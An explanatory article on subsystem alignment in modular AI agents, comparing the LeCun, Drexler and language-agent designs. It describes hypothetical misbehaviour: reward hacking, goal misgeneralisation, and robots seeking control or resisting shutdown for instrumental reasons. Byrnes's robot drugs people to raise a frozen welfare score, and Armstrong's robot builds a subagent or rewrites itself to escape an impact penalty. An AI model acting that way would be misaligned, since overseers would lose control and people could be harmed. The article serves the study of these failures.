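# Alignment between top-level objectives and learned subsystems in modular AI

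## What is a modular AI agent, and what does it mean for its parts to be aligned?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Some agents consist of a single trained network that turns observations directly into actions. Others are modular, meaning they have distinct parts with defined roles and connections. A household robot might have one part that recognises objects, another that predicts what will happen if its arm moves, and another that decides what to fetch.

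The planner holds the top-level objective, which is the goal that people have given to the system as a whole, and chooses what the other parts should do. It gives them subgoals, which are smaller goals that should help with the larger one. The planner sends subgoals and receives results through an interface, which may be a list of numbers, a function call or a paragraph of English.

Engineers write some parts by hand. A learned subsystem gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the part's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until the part scores well on some measure. Nobody writes down the rules it ends up following, so engineers can't find out what it aims at by reading the code, as they can with a handwritten part. They have to infer this from its behaviour or use methods that only partly reveal how it works internally.

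Building agents from modules is appealing for much the same reason as in ordinary software. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes modularity as the property that lets a solution to a subtask be reused regardless of how it works internally. A programmer, for example, can call a library function knowing little more than what it returns. Reuse also has a drawback, which the paper illustrates with a robot that has a ready-made skill for opening doors. The robot doesn't have to learn the movements afresh, but the skill may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. Modularity creates a further difficulty, because a planner that can use a part without information about how it works can also use it without information about the objective it actually pursues.

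### How a subsystem gets its goal

Much of the vocabulary here comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step the learner is in some state (its current situation) and takes an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the total the learner can expect from that point on if it follows its policy. For a cleaning robot that gets a point for each crumb it picks up, the doorway of a dirty kitchen has a high value, although standing there earns no points.

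A hierarchical reinforcement learner divides the policy into levels. In the most common formal version, the lower level is a set of "options". Klissarov and colleagues define an option by three components: a condition on the states where it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule giving the probability that it stops in each state. The high-level policy picks an option, lets it run to its end and picks another, so a handful of decisions may produce hundreds of small movements. Many options also have their own reward signal, called a pseudo-reward, which is separate from the task reward. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) describes a manager that chooses subgoals and receives the task reward, and a worker that receives a pseudo-reward for progress towards the current subgoal. Suppose the task is to deliver a parcel and the manager sets the subgoal "reach the stairs".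 The worker gets the same pseudo-reward for moving closer to the stairs whether or not it has dropped the parcel.

A cognitive architecture is a plan for a complete agent, with separate modules for functions such as perception, prediction and choice. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes one by LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist. In it, a world model predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module scores those results, and an actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. When such an agent plans at two levels, the upper level's "actions" are subgoals, which are conditions the lower level must meet, such as having the ingredients properly mixed. The cost module can also include hard-coded limits on behaviour. A guardrail objective is a cost term or constraint of this kind that is meant to rule out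 unsafe plans.

Agents built on language models pass goals down in words. One agent, the orchestrator, divides up a task and gives each subagent its subgoal as a written brief. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds this pattern in widely used tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Each subagent has its own store of text, a specialised prompt and a restricted list of tools, and returns its results to the main agent. *SemaClaw* (2026) calls the interface "fundamentally a prompt" and warns that everything depends on how well the orchestrator words the task, because there is no formal contract for a machine to check.

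According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries to its task. The company's engineers first let the lead agent write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Subagents' reports can also be very short. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a subagent reads a full order history and passes on only 50 to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

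These systems differ in how much a subgoal shapes the part that pursues it. A worker in a hierarchical learner learns its behaviour by training on pseudo-reward, so the subgoals help shape that behaviour. The lower level in LeCun's design runs a new search each time for actions that meet the conditions set by the level above. A subagent is usually fully trained before it receives its brief, which adds an instruction to behaviour its developer has already shaped on a wide range of other tasks.

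### The house and the stairs

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute named the general problem subsystem alignment, which means making sure that an agent's parts do not work against each other or optimise for something unintended. The paper surveys gaps in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, including how to build a single agent out of trustworthy parts.

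Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent designed to build houses. Houses need stairs, so it makes sense to assign the stairs to a separate part. But the agent should not start up a part whose only goal is to build stairs, because nothing in that goal would make the part leave room for a bedroom or stop when the house had enough stairs. Giving the part the whole objective, so that it weighs stairs against everything else a house needs, would defeat the purpose of dividing the work, since the agent would then contain a second house-builder. The subgoal has to be smaller than the main goal and still "point back" to it, so that the part pursues stairs in the context of houses. Demski and Garrabrant do not offer a general method for creating such subgoals.

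They also give a version with higher stakes. An agent whose goal is to save the world may spend much of its time on the subgoal of making money, and may create a sub-agent with that as its only goal. The sub-agent could then propose plans that appear only to make money but would destroy the world to make more. This version adds a difficulty that the stairs example does not show. A planner judges its parts by what they report, and it is hard to ask a part to do something without also rewarding it for merely convincing the rest of the system that it has done so.

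### Three places where the goal can change

When a modular agent builds a house for a family, the family's goal can be distorted at any of three steps. People turn their wishes into a top-level objective, the planner turns the objective into subgoals, and training produces a part that is supposed to pursue them. Suppose the trained part builds stairs that are too steep for the grandmother who will live there. The objective may have covered bedrooms and cost but failed to mention her. Or it may have mentioned her, but the planner asked for the most compact flight possible. Or the planner may have asked for gentle stairs, but the part had learned the wrong lesson in training. Gentle flights in the practice houses all had many steps, so the part learned to add steps, but a flight with many steps is still steep in a cramped stairwell. The family sees the same stairs in each case, but the repairs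 are different. Rewording the objective will not help if the part learned the wrong lesson.

The specification gap is the difference between what people want and the top-level objective. It exists in every AI system, modular or not, and is a large part of what people usually mean by the alignment problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines alignment as ensuring that AI systems do what people want and continue to do so as they become more capable. People can rarely write down everything they want, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a proxy reward as misspecified whenever it does not rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective would.

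A proxy that is wrong in this sense can still be useful, but according to Goodhart's law it stops tracking what people want once a system optimises it hard. *Better Call Reward* (2026) measured this effect while training language models for legal reasoning with a proxy that rewarded surface features of their answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy score rose from -0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03.

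Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which this happens, which tend to appear in the following order as optimisation gets stronger:

- Regressional: the proxy is only loosely correlated with the goal, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone and finds them less able than it had hoped.
- Causal: the proxy goes along with the goal but does not bring it about, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain.
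- Extremal: hard optimisation reaches unusual cases where the old correlation no longer holds.
- Adversarial: another agent deliberately manipulates the proxy.

The adversarial form matters so much for subsystem alignment because the manipulating agent in a modular system could be one of the system's own parts.

Runaway optimisation is the pursuit of an objective with ever more means and no regard for what the objective leaves out. A house-builder that scored only the number of houses might cut down every tree in the district for timber. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) explains that when a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it optimises over, the system will often push the others to extreme values. He compares the result to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) reports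 that language models failed in ways resembling runaway optimisation on simplified tests with biological and economic themes.

Instrumental convergence is the tendency for the same means to be useful for very different goals. A program whose only goal is to compute digits of pi could compute more of them with more computers, and fewer if someone turned it off. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits the idea chiefly to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, and lists information, resources and self-preservation among the common means. Because almost any goal gives a system some reason to avoid being turned off, instrumental convergence bears on whether the system is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction or shutdown by those with authority over it. How far this reasoning goes is disputed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains why sceptics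 reject both premises of a common argument from misaligned goals to catastrophe.

The delegation gap is the difference between the top-level objective and the subgoal that the planner hands down. The worker that drops the parcel and the subagents with the vague brief on semiconductors are both examples, because each may do exactly what its subgoal specifies without serving the top-level objective. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that choosing subgoals that fit the higher goal is difficult even when one entity fully controls all its subsystems. That entity can at least change a subgoal at any time. If a subsystem has autonomy, the entity above it can no longer simply reset its goals. An orchestrator is between these two cases, because it can rewrite a brief in seconds but cannot change what training has done to the model that reads it.

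The training gap is the difference between a part's subgoal and what the part actually pursues after training. Demski and Garrabrant are fairly hopeful about parts that people design completely and about subgoals that an agent sets explicitly, provided that the designers know how to delegate robustly, which is difficult, as the four-word brief showed. They are more worried about parts found by search. Designers can divide a problem only as far as they understand it, and beyond that point they rely on trial and error. The part that scores best in the trials may have learned a goal that only correlated with the intended one. It may even be a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to score well on some objective, which may differ from the one its trainers intended.

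The difference often shows up under distributional shift, when the situations met in use differ from those seen in training. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) lists interfering humans and mechanical wear among the everyday causes. The standard illustration is CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the experiments of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully, but to the end of the level rather than to the coin.

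More varied training can repair this fault. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level, and those agents then found coins anywhere. But the experimenters knew which detail to vary. For a part with a complicated job, nobody can list in advance all the details that training happened to hold fixed, and the planner would have trouble noticing the problem later. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) compares the planner's position to that of an employer in economics who depends on people with their own information and aims. The supervising agent does not see what the lower agents have seen, and it cannot inspect their policies.

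## How would a design keep autonomy at the top?

A planner that cannot inspect its parts could still rely on them if they had no goals of their own. Some designs try to achieve this by keeping autonomy at the top. The top level decides what the system should pursue, and the parts below it only make predictions or carry out limited tasks. Of three such proposals, one puts the goals in a fixed mathematical function, another leaves them with the system's users, and a third writes them as English sentences.

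### LeCun's fixed cost

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent with six modules. Besides the world model, the cost module and the actor, it has a perception module, which estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings, and a short-term memory, which stores states and their costs. The sixth module, the configurator, adjusts the others to the task. For making tea, it might tune perception to pick out cups and kettles. This design divides the planner's work among several modules. The configurator sets subgoals, the cost module holds the objective and the actor searches for a plan.

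The cost module turns any state of the world, real or predicted, into a single number that measures the agent's "discomfort". The number is the sum of two costs:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Engineers fix the intrinsic cost (IC) in advance, and training never changes it. It is a weighted sum of simple terms, u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …, each of which gives the agent one basic drive. A robot's terms might cover overheating, a low battery and the pain of people nearby.

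TC is the critic, a learned subsystem that estimates future intrinsic cost. A robot that is far from its charger with a quarter of its battery left may not have incurred any intrinsic cost yet, but the critic can predict that cost without the world model having to simulate the next two hours. To train the critic, the agent retrieves from memory a past state s[τ] and the intrinsic cost it recorded some time later, IC(s[τ+δ]), then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error, (IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ]))². The configurator can also use the critic's learned cost to direct the agent towards a subgoal.

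Suppose someone asks a household robot to bring a cup of tea from the kitchen. LeCun's planning cycle has seven steps:

1. The perception module estimates the current state, s[0], and the cost module scores it.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as gripping the cup, lifting it and rolling towards the door.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, s[1] to s[T].
4. The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores. A plan that spills the tea gets a high total.
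5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total. If the modules are smooth mathematical functions, it can calculate how a small change to each action would affect the cost. Steps 2 to 5 may repeat many times.
6. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, and the cycle starts again from what its sensors now show.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs, which later help to train the critic.

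Engineers have long controlled machines this way and call it model-predictive control. The main difference is that LeCun's agent learns its world model and part of its cost function.

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, divides the cost into a task and its guardrails. The task cost measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal, while the guardrail costs apply to every state along the way. The actor looks for the actions that minimise

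D(s[T]) + Σₜ Σₖ Gₖ(s[t])

where D is the task cost and G₁, G₂ and so on are the guardrail costs. The world model works out each state from the one before it and the action taken: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).

If the task cost is the number of degrees the tea cools before it arrives, a short route past a toddler might have a task cost of 2 and a longer one 5. If the guardrail adds 2 for carrying a hot drink close to a child, the short route still has the lower total, 4 against 5. Raising the guardrail cost to 10 makes the robot take the longer route. But if something blocks that route, and the only other way is through a winter garden where the tea would lose 15 degrees, the robot goes past the toddler, because the total for the short route is 12, which is less than 15.

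*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the same weakness in reinforcement learning, where an optimiser that treats safety requirements as penalties may violate them in return for gains elsewhere. With a hard constraint, the planner rejects every plan that breaks it, however good the plan is otherwise, and may be left with no plan. LeCun's *World Models* (2026), the slides for a lecture at Brown University, describes a search for actions that accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails", which suggests constraints, but the diagrams show "guardrail costs", which suggests penalties.

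### Planning at several levels

For longer tasks, the agent plans at more than one level. In both lectures, LeCun uses the example of a trip from an office at New York University to Paris. The top level's objective is to minimise the distance to Paris. It searches for a plan using a world model that makes coarse predictions over long periods, and finds that the agent should first get to the airport. Minimising the distance to the airport then becomes the objective for the level below, which plans to go down to the street and take a taxi. Those steps can become targets for a still lower level, and so on down to individual movements.

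In LeCun's 2022 paper, the top level searches for abstract actions a2[2] and a2[4] that minimise C(s2[4]), the cost of its final predicted state. Each abstract action is a condition for the lower level to meet. The cost C(s[2]) measures how far the lower level's state at step 2 is from meeting the first condition, and the lower level searches for real actions that reduce this cost. LeCun calls the procedure greedy because the top level's plan is fixed before the lower level searches for a way to carry it out, and he suggests that optimising all the levels together would be better.

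When the top level delegates to lower levels, a plan that minimises the distance to the airport may still endanger pedestrians, and the top level's predictions may be too coarse to show the danger. The Harvard slides put guardrails at every level, so the level that predicts the taxi's path can also score the danger to people crossing the road.

Planning is slow, and because the agent has only one world model, it can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun's design therefore lets the agent turn practised plans into skills. A policy module trains on the actions that planning produced until it can produce similar ones directly from the current state, and several such modules can run at once. But a skill chooses its actions without using the world model or the cost, so the guardrails affect it only through the plans it learned to copy. If a robot practised carrying tea in a home without children,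 its skill has no examples of steering around a child.

### Why the cost is fixed, and what "safe by design" means

LeCun insists that neither training nor anyone outside should be able to alter the intrinsic cost, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". An agent that could retrain its own intrinsic cost could easily lower it by changing how it is measured, without changing anything in the world. The error would also spread to the critic, which learns to predict the intrinsic cost and would come to predict the altered one.

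The configurator's control over the weights is a possible loophole, because giving a fixed term a weight of zero would switch it off. LeCun warns that complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives, including any safety guardrails, hard to control, and he would leave flexible adjustment to the critic. The configurator directs all the other modules, but it may itself be a learned subsystem. LeCun calls it the "most mysterious" module because he does not know how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

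The Harvard slides call for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a trained network towards the behaviour its developers want. In another talk, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun makes clear that he is contrasting his design with language models. He explains in an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), that developers can fine-tune a model on common questions, but there are infinitely many possible questions, so some will always be unlike anything in its training. A planner with guardrails would handle an unfamiliar situation by predicting where each plan leads and avoiding those that score badly. Engineers could also change its behaviour by changing a cost function, without retraining it.

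The Harvard slides use a calculation to argue against language models. If each token has a probability e of introducing an error, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an average of one error per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer would have about a 37% chance of being correct. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, so it underestimates the accuracy of a model that checks and corrects its own work.

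Planning by search does not guarantee safety either. LeCun lists learning the cost modules and planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve. Writing an intrinsic cost that produces good behaviour is also hard. He expects people to find suitable objectives through trial and error in sandboxes (closed-off test environments), and compares the work to making laws.

LeCun's position had changed little by 2026. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he complains that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcomes of their actions, which "might be dangerous". His company, AMI Labs, promises systems that are "controllable and safe" and has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models. In the interview with Manyika, he said that even if AI systems outdo people at research, "we will still be their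 boss". *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes.

The complete architecture remains a "long-term vision" in the Brown slides, although parts of it exist. The slides show robots planning with learned world models, but in the diagram for one system, DINO-WM, the only cost is the distance between the predicted state and a target. Such results are evidence that planning with a learned model can work, but they do not test the guardrails.

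### Drexler's bounded services

LeCun's agent has drives that persist from one task to the next. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that highly capable AI does not need such drives. People mostly use AI for services such as translation and image recognition, and Drexler believes that a wide enough range of services could do everything people want from a general intelligence. Some services would coordinate others, and some would develop new ones under human guidance. He calls this model comprehensive AI services.

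Each service has a bounded task. A translation task, for example, ends when the system outputs the translated text. The system might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry to translate well, but such a task gives it no reason to acquire more computers or avoid shutdown. According to Drexler, such instrumental goals are closely linked to final goals of indefinite scope that concern the indefinite future. He supports this with the orthogonality thesis, a common premise in arguments that AI is dangerous, which holds that a system of any intelligence can have more or less any goal. If that is true, a very intelligent system can have a very limited goal.

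Drexler also argues that strong optimisation can narrow what a system does. If developers optimise a translator for efficiency as well as quality, computation spent on anything other than translation counts against it. This works best where the task has a clear end and the quality of the result is easy to judge. A brief such as "research the semiconductor shortage" has no clear end, because there is always more to find, and the quality of the result is not easy to judge.

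A second safeguard is to keep development separate from use. For example, a separate system builds translators, which do not rewrite themselves while people are using them. Developers can therefore test a stable product before they release it. Even if the networks inside a service are impossible to interpret, developers still decide how much computing power it has and which other services it can communicate with.

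For larger problems, planning services would suggest options with their likely costs and risks, and people would choose. If developers optimised an adviser to get its advice accepted, it might learn to manipulate its clients. Drexler proposes optimising it instead for the results its plans would have if people adopted them. He expects competition to lead people to hand tactical decisions to machines, because speed matters in markets and on battlefields. He sees much less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, since the stakes are higher, there is more time and people can evaluate the advice.

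Drexler accepts that people will want some systems that plan and act in the world, and writes that the advantages of his model "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling general-purpose agents. He also calls for more study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging among services that nobody designed as agents.

### Goals written in English

The third proposal, from the time of GPT-4, is in a paper by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* describes agents that keep their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences in a file. A language model does the reasoning, while a conventional program controls which sentences the model receives and how its answers affect the agent's actions.

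Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written backstory that includes its goals. The program records what the resident observes. A language model then rates the importance of these memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One resident, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening people across the town were discussing his chances.

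Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that written goals avoid two common failures of trained agents. The first is a badly chosen reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent would be told to put the red brick on the blue one, and its model's common sense would rule out the trick.

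The second failure occurred in CoinRun, where the reward was right but the agent learned the wrong goal. In another experiment, researchers trained agents to open chests in an environment with many chests and few keys. When the agents moved to one with many keys and few chests, they pursued keys for their own sake. A language agent whose written goal is to open chests could work out that spare keys are useless. Its designers could also add limits such as "Do not harm humans" to the goal.

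Since the plans are in plain text too, people or less capable AI systems could read them and stop a dangerous agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate how much this might matter with Joseph Carlsmith's earlier estimate, which implies about a 10% risk that artificial general intelligence would lead to a catastrophe through misalignment. If language agents make two steps in Carlsmith's argument ten times less likely and a third step half as likely, the risk falls to about 0.05%. With smaller reductions, it falls to 1.9%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose the size of the reductions using their own judgement.

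Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it would be very difficult for the language model to develop goals of its own and write plans that secretly serve them. Nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, and it has no information about how the agent works. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) do not change while the agent is running, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it. As a further check, a second model could grade each plan for danger, or the agent could act only when ten copies of the model recommend the same plan.

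The first part of this argument is weaker for today's tools. A subagent in Claude Code works from a prompt written for its role, so it has some information about the system it belongs to. The argument about memory depends on whether the text reveals what drives the agent's behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer but never appeared in its written reasoning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4 and were not strongly worried by it.

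They also expect language agents to struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation. To address this, they suggest adding modules that learn narrow skills through reinforcement learning. The top-level objective would still be readable, but the modules beneath it would again learn their behaviour from rewards.

### Where the goals are and who can change them

| | LeCun | Drexler | Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini |
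|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the goals? | In a fixed intrinsic cost and a cost for the current task | With people; each service has only its own task | In sentences in the agent's memory |
| Who can change them? | Engineers write the intrinsic cost; the configurator sets weights and subgoals | People, by choosing plans and requesting services | Anyone who can edit the memory; the language model also adds conclusions and plans |
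| Which parts are trained? | Perception, world model, critic, reactive skills and possibly the configurator | Most services, with development kept separate from use | The language model, and any added skills |
| What should stop a part from acting for itself? | Most parts only predict or score, and guardrails apply to the actor's plans | Tasks end, and developers limit each service's resources and connections | People can read the plans, and the model has no private long-term memory |

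All three designs try to put the goal where training cannot change it, but they still need trained parts to apply it. LeCun's robot can avoid hurting a toddler only if its world model predicts that the toddler will be in the way. The people in charge of Drexler's services choose among options that trained systems have drawn up. How a language agent applies "Do not harm humans" depends on how its language model interprets those words.

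## Would that stop runaway optimisation?

If every trained part of LeCun's robot worked perfectly, so that perception never missed a toddler and the world model never made a wrong prediction, the robot would carry out whatever plan had the lowest total cost. Its safety would then depend on what engineers had written into the cost function. LeCun's design stops training from changing the intrinsic part of that function, but this protects people only if the engineers specified that part correctly.

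### Hunger, pain and curiosity

LeCun's paper suggests hunger, pain and curiosity as drives that engineers might build into the intrinsic cost. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that each would give an AI system a reason to seek control over its situation. A robot's hunger could be a term that rises as its battery runs down. If the robot predicts that people may not recharge it, it can lower its expected cost by sweet-talking them, or by getting into a position where it can recharge without asking. A robot that avoids pain has a similar reason to make sure nobody can hurt it. A curious robot may predict that its owners won't give it enough new things to explore, and look for ways to explore without their permission.

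Control becomes useful because the planner and its critic look ahead, even though none of these drives is defined in terms of control. For example, a robot with a full battery can already give a poor score to a plan that leaves its charger locked in somebody else's garage.

Engineers could leave these three drives out, but Byrnes argues that curiosity may be essential and that many other goals, such as designing a better solar cell, have the same effect. LeCun includes curiosity so that the world model trains on varied situations. Without the hunger term, the robot would still have a reason to protect its power supply, since it cannot bring the tea with a flat battery.

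Treating AI systems well would not be enough without a separate cost term that made them care about people. People feel hunger, pain and curiosity too, and many of them make excellent colleagues, but most people also care about others for their own sake. Byrnes points out that sociopaths have the same three drives, and may return kindness only while doing so benefits them.

LeCun does propose such terms, including one that makes the pain of nearby humans unpleasant, but gives little detail on how to build them. Byrnes therefore sketches a version in which engineers record video from the robot's cameras and pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy and whether anyone is in pain. The engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost. If the robot then strapped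 people into beds and gave them morphine and heroin until they praised it deliriously, the frozen network might give the scene an almost perfect score, because the people would be joyful, grateful and free of pain.

Byrnes claims only that the design gives no strong reason to expect that a robot wouldn't do this. In a milder example, the robot edits films of happy people and discovers that certain odd textures make the frozen network's score rise sharply. Freezing the network stops the robot from tampering with it through training, but it also means that training can't correct the mistake.

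One reader objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost scores the perception module's description of the world, a list of numbers, rather than raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might help the score carry over to new situations, but thought it could make the rating harder, because people would have to judge lists of numbers whose meaning they don't know. A guardrail against resisting human control faces a related difficulty, since engineers would have to define resistance, and a robot that charms its owner into buying a second charger looks much like one having a friendly conversation.

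Roman Leventov, who took part in the discussion of Byrnes's essay, argued that a modified version of LeCun's architecture might be possible to align. His main addition is a module that tracks how much the choice of each plan depends on terms about people's welfare and how much on terms about power, resources or novelty. A robot can reasonably choose its arm movements to save battery power, but it should not usually choose what to do all day on that basis. If the module found that the robot had done so, the robot would plan again at a higher level, or the configurator would adjust the actor. Leventov would also slow the world model's learning so that the people and systems checking it could keep up.

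Leventov acknowledged that the new module could fail and that the robot might tamper with it. Byrnes replied that he had no idea what code would correspond to parts of the proposal. The module would be most useful against a robot that neglects people to save power. It would not catch the plan to drug people, because nearly all of that plan's appeal comes from the terms about people's welfare.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes an argument that does not depend on any particular drive. Developers never fully close the specification gap, and a trained system never quite matches its stated objective either, because its data are limited, its network can represent only some behaviours, and training stops before it finds the best one. These differences may do little harm until optimisation is strong enough for Goodhart's law to apply, and nobody can tell in advance how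 strong that is.

Maier and colleagues add that human control rules out some high-scoring courses of action, so strong optimisation tends to favour systems that resist human control. This step relies on instrumental convergence, which some researchers dispute. Maier and colleagues also describe the severe form of Goodhart's law as a plausible default, but do not prove that it will occur. They conclude that developers need to limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose systems.

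### Limits that do not reach what the planner builds

A designer could try to build such a limit into the planner by making it a satisficer, an agent that can stop once it reaches a target. A maximiser always chooses the option with the highest expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips would accept a 90% chance of having made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9, while a maximiser would keep looking for ways to make more.

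Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that this limit may not last. Whatever the score measures, the expected score is at least as high with a maximiser at work as with a satisficer:

E(score with a maximiser) ≥ E(score with a satisficer)

A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected score, while a satisficer sometimes settles for less, so a maximiser can usually expect to score at least as well. The main exception is when others punish an agent for being a maximiser. A satisficer that can rewrite itself may therefore find that becoming a maximiser is the easiest way to reach its target.

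A reader of Armstrong's essay supplied a numerical case. Sally is a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, and she is about to play a game that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses them she gets ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, because they meet her target. Her expected scores before the toss are:

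- If she remains a satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5
- If she becomes a maximiser: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only the second option reaches her target, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser.

Some readers thought the problem was Armstrong's definition of a satisficer. If anything above nine paperclips counts as nine, both options are worth 8.5 and Sally has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that an agent with a capped score is already a maximiser, because it tries to get as close to the cap as it can. It would not turn the world into paperclips, but it might count its nine paperclips obsessively to become slightly more certain that they were all there. A target for the expected score also allows strange gambles. One chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of ten, so Sally would be content with it, although she would almost certainly get nothing.

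A better objection is that a satisficer has no reason to become a maximiser if it can reach its target without changing. The game was designed so that Sally could not. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser would also meet the target, so the target does not rule it out. His argument shows that a target sometimes requires a dangerous plan and often permits one. How often a satisficer would choose such a plan depends on how it picks among acceptable options, which the definition of a satisficer does not specify.

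A planner in a modular system may cause runaway optimisation without rewriting itself. As another reader noted, a simple way to reach a modest target is often to build a helper that gathers resources without limit, and the helper may carry on after the target is met. For example, a house-building system with a target of one staircase could still start a subsystem that never stops building stairs.

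A different kind of limit penalises an agent for having too much effect on the world. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, examines a version called attainable utility preservation, which measures how much an agent has changed its own ability to achieve some other goal. His example is a robot on a grid with a blue button and a red button. The robot receives a reward when any robot reaches the blue button, and is penalised if it becomes better able to reach the red button than it would have been if it had done nothing.

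The robot starts eight squares from the red button. Suppose each turn of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. Reaching the red button is then worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, from the starting square and 0.9 from a square next to the button. A short corridor to the blue button runs past the red one, so taking the corridor incurs a penalty of up to 0.9 − 0.43 = 0.47, multiplied by a weight the designers choose. If the weight is high enough, the robot takes the longer route.

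However, the parts of a second robot are lying near the start. The first robot can assemble them and send the second robot down the short corridor. When the second robot passes the red button, the first is still eight squares away, so its own ability to reach the button has not changed and the penalty is zero.

This works only if the first robot cannot redirect the second. If the second robot obeyed a shout of "go south", the first could get the red button pressed in one turn, and the penalty would rise. Armstrong concludes that an agent has to give up some control over its subagent to escape the penalty, so a rule meant to restrain the agent gives it a reason to build a subagent it cannot fully control.

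Another version of the penalty compares each action with doing nothing on that turn. The first robot can program the second to wait for two turns and then act without restriction. Building the second robot and switching it on do not affect the first robot's ability to reach the red button, so neither step incurs a penalty. From then on the first robot does nothing, so its penalty stays at zero whatever the second robot does. The loophole doesn't always require a second robot. If the first robot disables its own ability to turn, it can walk straight past the red button without becoming able to press it.

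The penalty still prevents some actions. If the only short route runs over the red button, the second robot incurs a penalty for taking it, because the first robot would gain by waiting for the second to reach the button. A version that penalises any loss of ability also stops the first robot from giving away its only pair of legs. Designers could add constraints by protecting many other goals as well as the red button. Armstrong expects a capable agent to have enough possible actions to get round many of these constraints, especially since it only has to find a plan with a lower penalty than the alternatives.

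These loopholes affect limits on what the planner itself does or could do. They matter less for a guardrail that scores the state of the world. If the guardrail adds a penalty whenever hot tea is close to a toddler, the penalty applies whichever robot carries the tea. The planner still has to predict what the second robot will do, which is harder when it has given up control of that robot.

### Would people keep using tools?

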